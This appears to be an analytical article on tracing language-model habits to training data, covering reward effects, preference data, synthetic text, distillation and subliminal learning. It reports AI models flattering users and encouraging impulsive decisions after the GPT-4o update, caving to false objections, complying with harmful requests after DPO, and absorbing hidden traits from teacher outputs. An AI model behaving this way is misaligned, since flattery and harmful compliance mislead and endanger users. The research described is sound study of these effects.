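The instruction to use playful language explained part of this. But mentions also seemed to rise from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher, doing so in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

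OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. To find out whether the habit had spread, it tracked mentions of goblins during training both with and without the instruction. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from a much lower starting point without the instruction.

The model's own answers then probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company describes a loop in which a reward makes a phrase more common, the model's answers become fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training makes the phrase more common still. A search of this private data would have found many examples that mention goblins,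 but the reward may have produced many of them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid them. According to Mother Jones, the instruction also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, unless the user's question clearly called for them.

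An outsider who searched a public corpus would have reached a different conclusion. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT's goblin problem* describes goblins as mischievous creatures of folklore that feature in fantasy and science fiction. A search for "filthy little goblins" would mostly return fantasy novels, guides to role-playing games and forum posts about them. These pages explain well why the model associates goblins with being small, dirty and troublesome. But they were on the web long before GPT-5.1, so they can't explain why the model's use of the word nearly tripled.

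OpenAI similarly argues that a broad internet trend would have affected ChatGPT's answers more evenly. The concentration in Nerdy answers is weak evidence by itself, because an instruction to be playful could bring out a habit the model had learned anywhere. The audit of the reward is more convincing because it compared answers to the same tasks.

All of this is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check it. OpenAI gives percentage increases but not how often the words appeared originally. It reports how many datasets showed the reward favoring creature words, but not by how much. It also doesn't describe retraining the same model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test.

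The reward was not a direct record of human votes either. OpenAI describes it as a signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, and doesn't explain how it calculated the scores. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's post does not mention any. People may have influenced the reward earlier, for instance by rating sample answers. The public evidence shows that the scoring system accidentally favored mentions of goblins, but doesn't show that human raters preferred them.

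### Do raters prefer "AI words"?

Human raters are a more plausible source of "delve" and similar words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence in two steps. They first compared the base version of Llama 3.2-3B with the Instruct version, which had gone through post-training, including DPO. They gave each model the first half of each of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had it write a continuation. The table shows how often a few words appeared in the continuations.

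| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,342% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,193% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,590% |

The largest percentages depend on very small counts. The base model wrote 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million means it used "nuanced" only once or twice. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar. The overall pattern is much more reliable. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the people who wrote the original abstracts did.

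The second step tested whether people prefer text that contains such words. Juzek and Ward had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many of the listed words it contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths but very different scores. They recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After exclusions, 4,039 choices remained, and participants picked the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

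Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their analysis overstates the evidence for it. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tests whether the 52.4 percent differs from zero rather than from 50 percent, the relevant comparison. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a gap that chance could easily produce.

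Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain the change in the model. DPO can amplify a slight preference. If raters choose one version 52.4 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula above implies that training to the optimum would multiply that version's odds by about 2.6. "Nuanced", however, became more than 80 times as common. The comparison is rough, because the participants judged whole abstracts rather than single words, and developers' raters may have stronger preferences.

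"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also fits the theory poorly. Participants chose the version with more of the listed words 46.6 percent of the time when that version included "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have noticed the word and reacted against it. They saw something similar in their 2024 study, in which participants in India significantly preferred abstracts without the overused words when the alternative had "delve" in its first sentence. Across all the items in that study, they found no significant preference either way. For the 2025 experiment, they removed every version that contained "delve" or any of the 20 other words from the earlier study, so its result doesn't directly concern those words.

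The participants in Juzek and Ward's study may not have behaved like a developer's raters. The researchers excluded 46.8 percent of them, mostly for failing attention checks. Such exclusions are standard practice, and the researchers cite other studies with similar rates. But they suggest that rushed raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality because they don't have time to judge the content. If so, the exclusions could have removed some of the people most likely to favor those words.

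Another weakness of the comparison between the two Llama models is that the Instruct model went through instruction tuning, tool-use training and safety training as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other steps is known to cause overuse of particular words. *The One-Word Census* (2026) has since reported a case in which fine-tuning was the main cause. OLMo 3.1 32B was asked to pick a word about 200 times at each stage of training. The base version never chose "serendipity", but after supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common choice, at 14 percent. DPO then lowered the figure to 7 percent, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 2 percent.

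"Serendipity" appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, so the word count alone would have given a researcher with the complete data little reason to suspect them. Part of the jump may come from the model learning to answer questions, and two smaller models never produced the word in the same test. Still, a difference between a base model and its finished version shows that post-training had an effect, though researchers need the intermediate checkpoints to identify which stage caused it.

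Some writers have suggested that "delve" comes from the English spoken by raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward (2024) searched for the overused words in a collection of texts from different varieties of English, with about a million words for most varieties, and found none in which the words were especially common. But this is another search of public text, and it can't show how raters judge answers, because people may reward a word in an assistant's answer that they would rarely write themselves.

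### Tracing a behavior to open preference data

When a developer publishes its preference data, researchers can change the judgments and retrain the model. Xiao and Aranguri did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) with OLMo 2 7B, an open model from Ai2. They noticed that after DPO the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The pre-DPO version almost always refused.

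The DPO data contained 378,341 pairs. A pool of 20 language models had written the answers, and another model, GPT-4o, had graded them in place of human raters. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. They measured how the activations differed between harmful answers and refusals, and ranked pairs higher when the chosen and rejected answers differed in a similar way. In many of the top-ranked pairs, GPT-4o had mistakenly graded an answer that complied with a harmful request above one that refused.

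They then retrained the model on altered versions of the data. The table shows how often it gave harmful answers to 120 test prompts.

| Change to the data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs at random | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

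Removing the top-ranked pairs, about 8 percent of the data, cut the behavior by 63 percent with little effect on the model's other abilities. Swapping their labels instead reduced the behavior further, although the model did somewhat worse at math afterward. Swapping random labels also reduced it, so part of that improvement did not depend on the ranking. The swap is still good evidence that the judgments mattered, because it changed only the preferences and kept every answer in the data.

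The same method failed on a different behavior. Blank and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct multiple-choice answer after the user objected. This form of sycophancy rose from about 12 percent after fine-tuning to 32 percent after DPO. They searched the roughly 260,000 preference pairs for examples of it but found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and the model did not give in to a false objection in any of them.

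In almost half of the pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer came from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so searching the text could not show which dataset made the model sycophantic and which made it stubborn.

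The model probably learned a general difference between the two writers. The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the results. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, without contrasting answers, had less than half the effect.

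Removing the 60,000 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri's method ranked highest did not reduce the sycophancy, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. Any 75,000 pairs chosen at random were enough to produce all of it. These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one type of question, so larger models may behave differently. But they show that an attribution method can have all of the preference data and still find no small group of examples responsible for a behavior.

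A researcher who can't see a model's preference data might use an open preference dataset instead. Its answers could be similar to the developer's, but the judgments of them may differ. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in several open datasets with the scores of an independent reward model, a system trained to predict which answers are better. In most task categories, the two disagreed on a non-negligible share of pairs. An open dataset might therefore push a surrogate model in a direction that the developer's data did not.

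### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation on May 2.

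The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favor more agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal based on users' clicks scores them 0.4 and 0.8. The last two columns show the combined score under two different weightings.

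| Answer | Primary signal | User feedback | Feedback weighted 20% | Feedback weighted 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Raising a single number in the training setup from 20 to 40 percent changes which answer the model learns to prefer, from the candid one to the flattering one. An outsider looking for the source of this change in a public corpus might find flattery in sales copy, self-help books and fan mail, but that text was the same at both settings.

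OpenAI's usual checks did not prevent the release. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage and released the update because of the users' reactions. User approval was therefore part of both the reward and the evidence that the update was an improvement.

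The feedback signal is a plausible cause, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't isolate its effect. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so the model's return to normal does not show how much of the flattery came from user feedback.

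## Text written by models for training

Synthetic data, which is training text written by models, is easier to study than preference judgments because once a developer releases it, researchers can search it like any other text. If the developer keeps it private, the closest public match is often the web page that a model rewrote or an article that quotes the same phrase.

### Kinds and amounts

Most of the documented volume is rephrased web pages. A developer takes pages from a crawl and has a model rewrite them, for example as encyclopedia articles or as questions and answers. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA describes using five rewriting prompts on medium-high-quality pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

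DatologyAI, an outside supplier, generated over 8 trillion tokens for the developer Arcee. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), about 6.5 trillion of these are rephrased web text, 1 trillion are multilingual text and 800 billion are code. Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. If that mix includes everything DatologyAI generated, models wrote about 40 percent of it.

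Models also write textbooks and problems, starting from a topic or an example instead of a whole page. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a small model to write textbook chapters that averaged about 450 tokens and often included exercises. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA generated 5.4 million summaries of court cases, questions from Wikipedia articles, and new questions modeled on the training portions of public tests.

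Dialogue is scarce on the web. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI had GPT-4o label 10,000 samples of web text and estimated that less than 2.7 percent of it is conversational. Developers once used written questions and answers mainly in post-training, but some now add them to pretraining too. One public NVIDIA dataset made for pretraining contains examples in code, math and general knowledge. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), models from two other developers, Qwen and DeepSeek, wrote much of it.

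Some developers also write a document describing the character they want a model to have. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) notes that some laboratories generate preference comparisons from a written set of principles. Anthropic publishes the constitution it wrote for Claude, in which it says it is uncertain whether Claude is conscious and asks Claude to remain uncertain too. Outsiders can read that document, but generally not the training examples a developer produces from it.

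The table lists some documented amounts of model-written training text. FinePhrase, a dataset from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), consists of web pages rephrased by a small model.

| Data | Model-written text | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, mid-training | About 57 billion of 100 billion tokens | Public |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, one round of rephrasing | 2.1 trillion tokens | Public, in Nemotron-CC-v2.1 |
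| Arcee's Trinity models | Over 8 trillion tokens | Made by a commercial supplier |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion tokens | Public |
| Cosmopedia, second version | About 27 billion tokens | Public |

Other developers reuse the public datasets heavily. About 70 percent of the 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's public collection, which mixes ordinary and model-written text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) repeats NVIDIA's rephrased pages several times in its training data and omits NVIDIA's large pools of medium-quality web text. A researcher tracing either model should search NVIDIA's collection before searching a raw crawl.

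This option doesn't exist for the leading closed-data models, whose developers keep their synthetic data private.

### Tracing "As an AI language model"

The best test of a web-only search is a case where all the data is open. Šekrst studied where language models get their standard statements about themselves, such as "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings". She mainly studied OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model for which Ai2 has released the post-training data and copies of the model saved throughout training.

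She counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in four collections. It never appears in the Pile, which predates most chatbot text. In version 1.7 of Dolma, it appears 0.28 times per billion tokens. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, the rate is 2,664 per billion, and in its preference data it is 4,907. (The last figure includes rejected answers as well as chosen ones, so it does not show that training favored the phrase at that stage.)

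To see when the model learned the formula, Šekrst gave each saved copy the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words: "feelings", "emotions", "opinions", "access", "hands" and "data". She scaled the six probabilities to add up to 1, so each figure is a word's share of their total, not its probability over the whole vocabulary. In a separate test, she had the models continue 50 prompts about inner life and counted how often they described themselves as an AI.

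| Stage of training | "feelings" | "access" | Continuations with an AI self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 trillion tokens of pretraining | 0.001 | 0.963 | 1.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.246 | 0.242 | 31.1% |
| After preference optimization | 0.231 | 0.205 | 33.5% |
| Finished model | 0.213 | 0.247 | 33.8% |

The figure for "feelings" stayed between 0.0006 and 0.02 from the first billion tokens of pretraining onward, although Šekrst had predicted that the model would pick up the formula from web pages containing chatbot transcripts. Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens then made the figure nearly 200 times as large as it had been at the end of pretraining.

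If the fine-tuning data were private, a researcher would have only Dolma to search. A rate of 0.28 per billion over 2,605 billion tokens gives about 730 occurrences, and Šekrst's exact count is 742. Each would contain the model's exact words. Some would probably be pasted chatbot answers, and others news stories quoting them. If a search tool showed ten of these, it would seem to have found the source of the model's words.

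Even with both collections, the researcher could not settle the question by counting. The fine-tuning data contains the phrase 1,737 times, only 2.3 times as many as Dolma. For some related phrases, the raw counts point the wrong way:

| Phrase | Count in Dolma | Count in fine-tuning data | Dolma, per billion tokens | Fine-tuning data, per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 742 | 1,737 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
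| as an AI, I | 229 | 4,458 | 0.09 | 6,837 |
| I am an AI | 1,795 | 331 | 0.69 | 508 |
| I don't have feelings | 7,667 | 114 | 2.94 | 175 |
| I don't have access | 259,900 | 475 | 99.8 | 729 |
| I don't have time | 954,419 | 69 | 366 | 106 |

"I don't have feelings" appears 67 times as often in Dolma as in the fine-tuning data. Someone comparing only the counts would conclude that the model learned the sentence from the web, but most of the examples there are presumably by people writing about themselves.

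### Density and the assistant's turn

Density is more informative because the effect of each occurrence on a model depends on what else is in the training data at that stage. In Dolma, the pretraining corpus, "as an AI language model" appears about once every 3.5 billion tokens. The same amount of text contains "I don't have access" about 350 times and "I don't have feelings" about 10 times, so most of what the model learns about completing "I don't have" comes from sentences unrelated to AI. In the fine-tuning data, "as an AI language model" appears about once every 375,000 tokens, and "I don't have access" is only four times as common as "I don't have feelings", compared with 34 times in Dolma.

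Density should be measured over a whole stage of training, because it means little for a single document. A 500-token web page that uses the phrase once has a density of 2 million per billion, far higher than the fine-tuning data, but during training that page is mixed with trillions of other tokens. A researcher with only a proxy corpus can find dense pages but can't tell whether the developer trained on them as a concentrated set.

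Position in the dialogue also matters, because training makes a phrase more likely after text similar to what preceded it in the training data. On a web page, "As an AI language model" might follow a journalist's account of a conversation with ChatGPT, so the model learns to produce the phrase when continuing that kind of article. In fine-tuning data, special markers show whose turn it is. When the phrase comes right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model learns to begin its own answers with it.

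Šekrst tested the effect of these markers by running the finished model without them. The share of continuations in which it described itself as an AI dropped from 33.8 to 5.2 percent, not far above the base model's 1.8 percent. She acknowledges that part of the drop may come from giving a chat model an unfamiliar format. The position can't explain everything either, because fine-tuning still changed the result in her test with "feelings", which also used no markers. However, the prompt in that test contained the opening phrase.

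Šekrst measured this model just before and just after fine-tuning, which gives strong evidence that fine-tuning was the source in its case. The evidence that the 1,737 occurrences themselves were responsible is weaker, because she did not retrain the model without them, and the rest of the fine-tuning data also taught it to answer questions as an assistant. She also did not count the user's turns separately from the assistant's, although few users would describe themselves as an AI language model. Her counts also combine answers written by models with answers written by people. The wording suggests that many came from chatbots, possibly including other developers' chatbots.

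Dolma v1.7 only approximates OLMo 2's pretraining data, so the real web count could be higher or lower than 742. However, the densities differ by more than 9,000-fold, and the approximation would have to be extremely poor to reverse that difference. The model's size is a more serious limitation, because a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might learn much more from a few hundred web pages.

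Newer training methods also make pretraining and fine-tuning harder to separate. NVIDIA includes fine-tuning-style questions and answers in the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so a base model trained this way may already have learned from much text in an assistant's style. A researcher who finds the habit in such a model cannot assume it came from the web.

### What a model adds when it rewrites a page

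With rephrased pages, the public original really did contribute to the training text, but the model that rewrote it also made changes. Suppose a web page about a bakery mentions that 3 kilograms of flour make 20 loaves. A developer has a model turn the page into a math problem, and it writes:

"Problem: A bakery uses 3 kg of flour to make 20 loaves. How much flour does it need for 50 loaves? Solution: Each loaf takes 0.15 kg, so 50 loaves take 8.5 kg."

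The bakery and the first two quantities come from the original web page. The rewrite added the heading, the question, the method and the mistake (the correct answer is 7.5). If another model trains on this text and later gives the same wrong answer, a search of a web corpus might return the original page, which contains no mistake.

Such additions can recur across a very large dataset. Niklaus and colleagues asked several small models to rewrite web pages as math problems and examined 10,000 results from each. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its results with "Problem:". In a smaller sample from SmolLM2, only 68 percent of the results had a complete solution. Models trained on text like this may learn to use a fixed opening or stop early, even if few of the original pages do either.

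Rewriting also removes material. *From Data to Device* (2026) used a model to rewrite German web pages as textbooks or blog posts, which reduced 83.9 billion tokens to 73.3 billion. The researchers think the model mostly left out repetitive, colloquial and noneducational passages. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewritten pages averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for web pages in the source corpus, partly because the researchers limited rewrites to 1,024 tokens. If a developer trains a model only on rewrites, a search of the public corpus can match a sentence that the model was never trained on.

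Some rewriting methods change the content on purpose. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes a guided rewriting method called REWIRE and compares 1,000 original pages with their rewrites. The rewrites were usually closer in meaning to their originals than two random web pages are to each other, but less close than ordinary rephrasings are. The content of some pages changed significantly, and for those pages the original may be no more useful as a stand-in for the rewrite than another page on the same topic.

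### Which part the original can explain

To measure what rephrasing adds, researchers need to compare models trained on the same source text with and without rephrased versions. DatologyAI did this with 1-billion-parameter models and 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text. A model trained twice on the original text averaged 45.5 percent across 14 tests, while a model trained once on the original and once on a rephrased version averaged 49.2 percent. Both runs used the same source text, so the original pages alone cannot explain the 3.7-point difference.

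DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in this result, but Niklaus and colleagues found something similar. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 21 billion tokens. The mixed models in the table were trained half on original pages from a high-quality web collection and half on rephrasings of pages from that collection. The scores are averages over 12 tests.

| Format of the rephrased text | Rephrased text only | Half original, half rephrased |
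|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Table with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Math problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |

Training on the original pages alone gave a score of 11.82. Repeating a training run with different random settings usually changed the score by less than half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The gains were uneven. Compared with a model trained on DCLM, a different web corpus, a model trained partly on the table format scored 18.7 points higher on a reading-comprehension test but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (7.66 against 9.25). Mixing original pages back in mainly restored common sense. Ordinary web text therefore seems to be the better explanation for a model's common sense, and the rephrased text for much of its skill at answering questions about a passage. Niklaus and colleagues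 point out that some of that skill may be familiarity with the format of the tests, which the original pages can't explain either.

Rephrasing may also help a model use facts that were already in its training data. When NVIDIA added the questions it had generated from Wikipedia to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run, accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40.2 to 50.2 percent. Wikipedia is one of NVIDIA's regular sources, so the model had probably already been trained on many of the articles. A search would correctly find the article that states a fact, but the generated questions might be the reason the model can answer a question about it.

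A public page and its rephrasings can state the same fact and still affect a model differently. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same statement. The model could recite the fact but was much worse at applying it or combining it with other facts. Training eight times as long did not help, but training on 24 varied prompts about the fact narrowed the gap.

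*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found almost no benefit from rephrasing in one comparison. The researchers trained a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion more tokens, using either original web pages or questions and answers that a model had written from the same pages. The average score on six tests rose from 0.373 to 0.440 with the original pages and to 0.441 with the rewritten versions.

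This result is weaker support for using public pages as substitutes than the averages suggest. About three-quarters of the improvement with the original pages came from a single math test, and every run included the same math data, which may have produced most of the gain in both cases. The comparisons also didn't measure writing style, which could be very different in two models with the same average. For a closed-data model, the original page is therefore reasonable evidence of where a fact came from, but poor evidence of why the model presents it as a numbered tutorial or makes the same mistake each time.

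## Outputs of other developers' models

Developers sometimes train on text written by another company's model. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, since leading developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects when competitors distill Claude without permission. In that case, the teacher's answers are hidden data, but a proxy corpus may still contain many posts that quote similar answers.

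### What a student learns from a teacher

In the simplest form, a developer collects the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student on them as it would on answers by people. The student sees only the words the teacher happened to write. A developer who can run the teacher itself can also use its output probabilities, which show how likely the teacher was to write every other token at each point. Training then reduces the gap between the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ and the student's $p_S$, for example by lowering this sum over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary:

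$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Suppose a teacher model is about to refuse a request. It gives "Sorry" a probability of 60 percent as its first word, "Unfortunately" 30 percent and "No" 10 percent, while the student model gives them 20, 20 and 60 percent. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.60, and it reaches zero only when the student matches all three probabilities. If the developer has only the teacher's text, and the teacher's answer begins with "Unfortunately", the student can't learn from that answer that "Sorry" was more likely. It would need many answers to learn that.

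A teacher model can pass on a preference through its probabilities without writing any text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a small student model the first 64 tokens of documents from the Pile and had it write the continuations. A teacher they had trained to favor bears then supplied its probabilities for each next token. They screened the openings and continuations for bears and related words, but the student still came to favor bears. Most of the preference seems to have come from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. Leaving 43 of those names out of the calculation sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A complete archive of the text in this training run would contain no mention of bears and nothing written by the teacher, only text from public documents and the student's own continuations.

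A teacher model can also supply reward signals by grading a student model's answers. Seetharaman and Arámburo describe distillation this way in their reporting for Reuters.

Competitors who train a model on a commercial chatbot's outputs usually get only its text. The text can pass on facts, worked answers and favorite phrases, but it passes on a style of reasoning only if it includes the reasoning, which many products hide. Developers can easily delete refusals before training. Anthropic expects that models distilled from Claude without permission would probably lack its safeguards, but reports no test of this.

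However, deleting refusals may not remove all of a teacher's caution. *Imprinting* (2026) compares two teacher versions of Qwen3-32B, one that accepts harmful requests and one that avoids harm. Divergence tokens, the places where a teacher's particular leaning changes which token it picks, make up only about 2 percent of positions. In the cautious teacher's answers, they are concentrated among function words (small grammatical words). They don't form an obvious safety vocabulary in either teacher's answers, and a filter that looks for words like "harmful" would miss most of them.

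### A model that gives the wrong name

Suppose a company other than OpenAI releases a new model. When a user asks who made it, the model answers that it is ChatGPT, from OpenAI. Many people would conclude that the company trained the model on ChatGPT's answers.

A tester should first check the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, has a default system prompt that identifies it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. A reseller can replace such a prompt with one that contains a different name, and the model's answer about its identity is then not evidence of how it was trained.

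If the system prompt isn't responsible, the developer may have deliberately distilled another model, or its web crawl may have accidentally picked up chatbot transcripts that people posted online. DeepSeek disclosed that its crawled pages contain many answers by OpenAI's models, which supports the accidental explanation for its own base model. A developer could also have downloaded an open dataset of ChatGPT dialogues without ever sending OpenAI a query.

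The explanations predict different things:

| Observation | Trained on ChatGPT's answers | Picked up from web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | The model rarely gives the name | The model already gives it when continuing a chatbot conversation |
| Names across many trials | Almost always ChatGPT | Mostly ChatGPT, with some other assistants |
| Different languages | The name is most common in languages the developer queried | The name follows what people post in each language |
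| Other behavior | ChatGPT's layouts, refusals and rare phrases appear too | The name appears with few of ChatGPT's other habits |
| Retraining on a crawl without transcripts | Little change | The mistake mostly disappears |

None of these is decisive alone. A name that appears only after fine-tuning suggests distillation but doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning also teaches a model to speak as an assistant. If the developer's examples never name the assistant, the model may use the name of the assistant it read about most often in pretraining. Šekrst's results for OLMo 2 are some evidence against web text as the source, since chatbot phrases in it had almost no visible effect before fine-tuning. However, that model is small, and newer crawls contain more chatbot text.

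A model giving the wrong name for itself is weaker evidence of deliberate distillation than it seems, because a developer who distills on purpose has good reason to delete the other model's name. If, for example, 30 percent of deliberately distilled models give the wrong name, compared with 20 percent of models that saw only web transcripts, then someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of distillation to 60 percent after seeing a wrong name. A correct name should lower it only to 47 percent.

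A search of a proxy corpus can't help much here. It would return news stories about ChatGPT and pasted conversations whichever explanation is true.

### The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. It said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defenses.

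Anthropic published a more specific accusation 11 days later. It said that three Chinese developers had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. None of this evidence depends on a resemblance between Claude's answers and those of the other companies' models.

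The exchanges could be a large amount of post-training data. If each contained 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, MiniMax's would come to 13 billion tokens, about eight times all the post-training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. DeepSeek's would come to 150 million tokens, about 9 percent of the OLMo data.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric and to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. It also asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks were meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those topics. If so, a search for the source of the avoidance would probably return Chinese state media, even though the training examples came from an American model.

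Outsiders can't check these claims, because Anthropic and OpenAI hold the logs. Even complete logs would show only the accounts' prompts and the responses, not whether the accused developers trained on them. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) asks where illegitimate copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

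Many later statements repeat the accusations without adding independent evidence. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, Toner (2026) cited OpenAI's letter, a Google report and Anthropic's post. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek created R1 through distillation. He added that a DeepSeek paper describes using external data to improve the model, but external data could mean many things besides answers from OpenAI. ASIS International describes a memo in which the White House adviser Michael Kratsios also accuses actors in China of industrial-scale distillation.

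DeepSeek's statement about its web data could innocently explain why its base model might resemble OpenAI's, and a resemblance alone would not refute that explanation. But the statement concerns pages that DeepSeek crawled, so it doesn't address the accounts that Anthropic says it traced to DeepSeek's researchers. DeepSeek's training data is documented to have included text by OpenAI's models, but the claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax trained on answers they had extracted from Claude is still an allegation.

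### A love of owls in lists of numbers

In the examples so far, the teacher's text visibly contains what the student learns from it. Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can also learn traits that the text does not visibly contain. They called this effect subliminal learning in their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as the owl, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask it for its favorite animal. In Nief and colleagues' own runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming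 an owl rose from 1.3 percent to as much as 21.4 percent.

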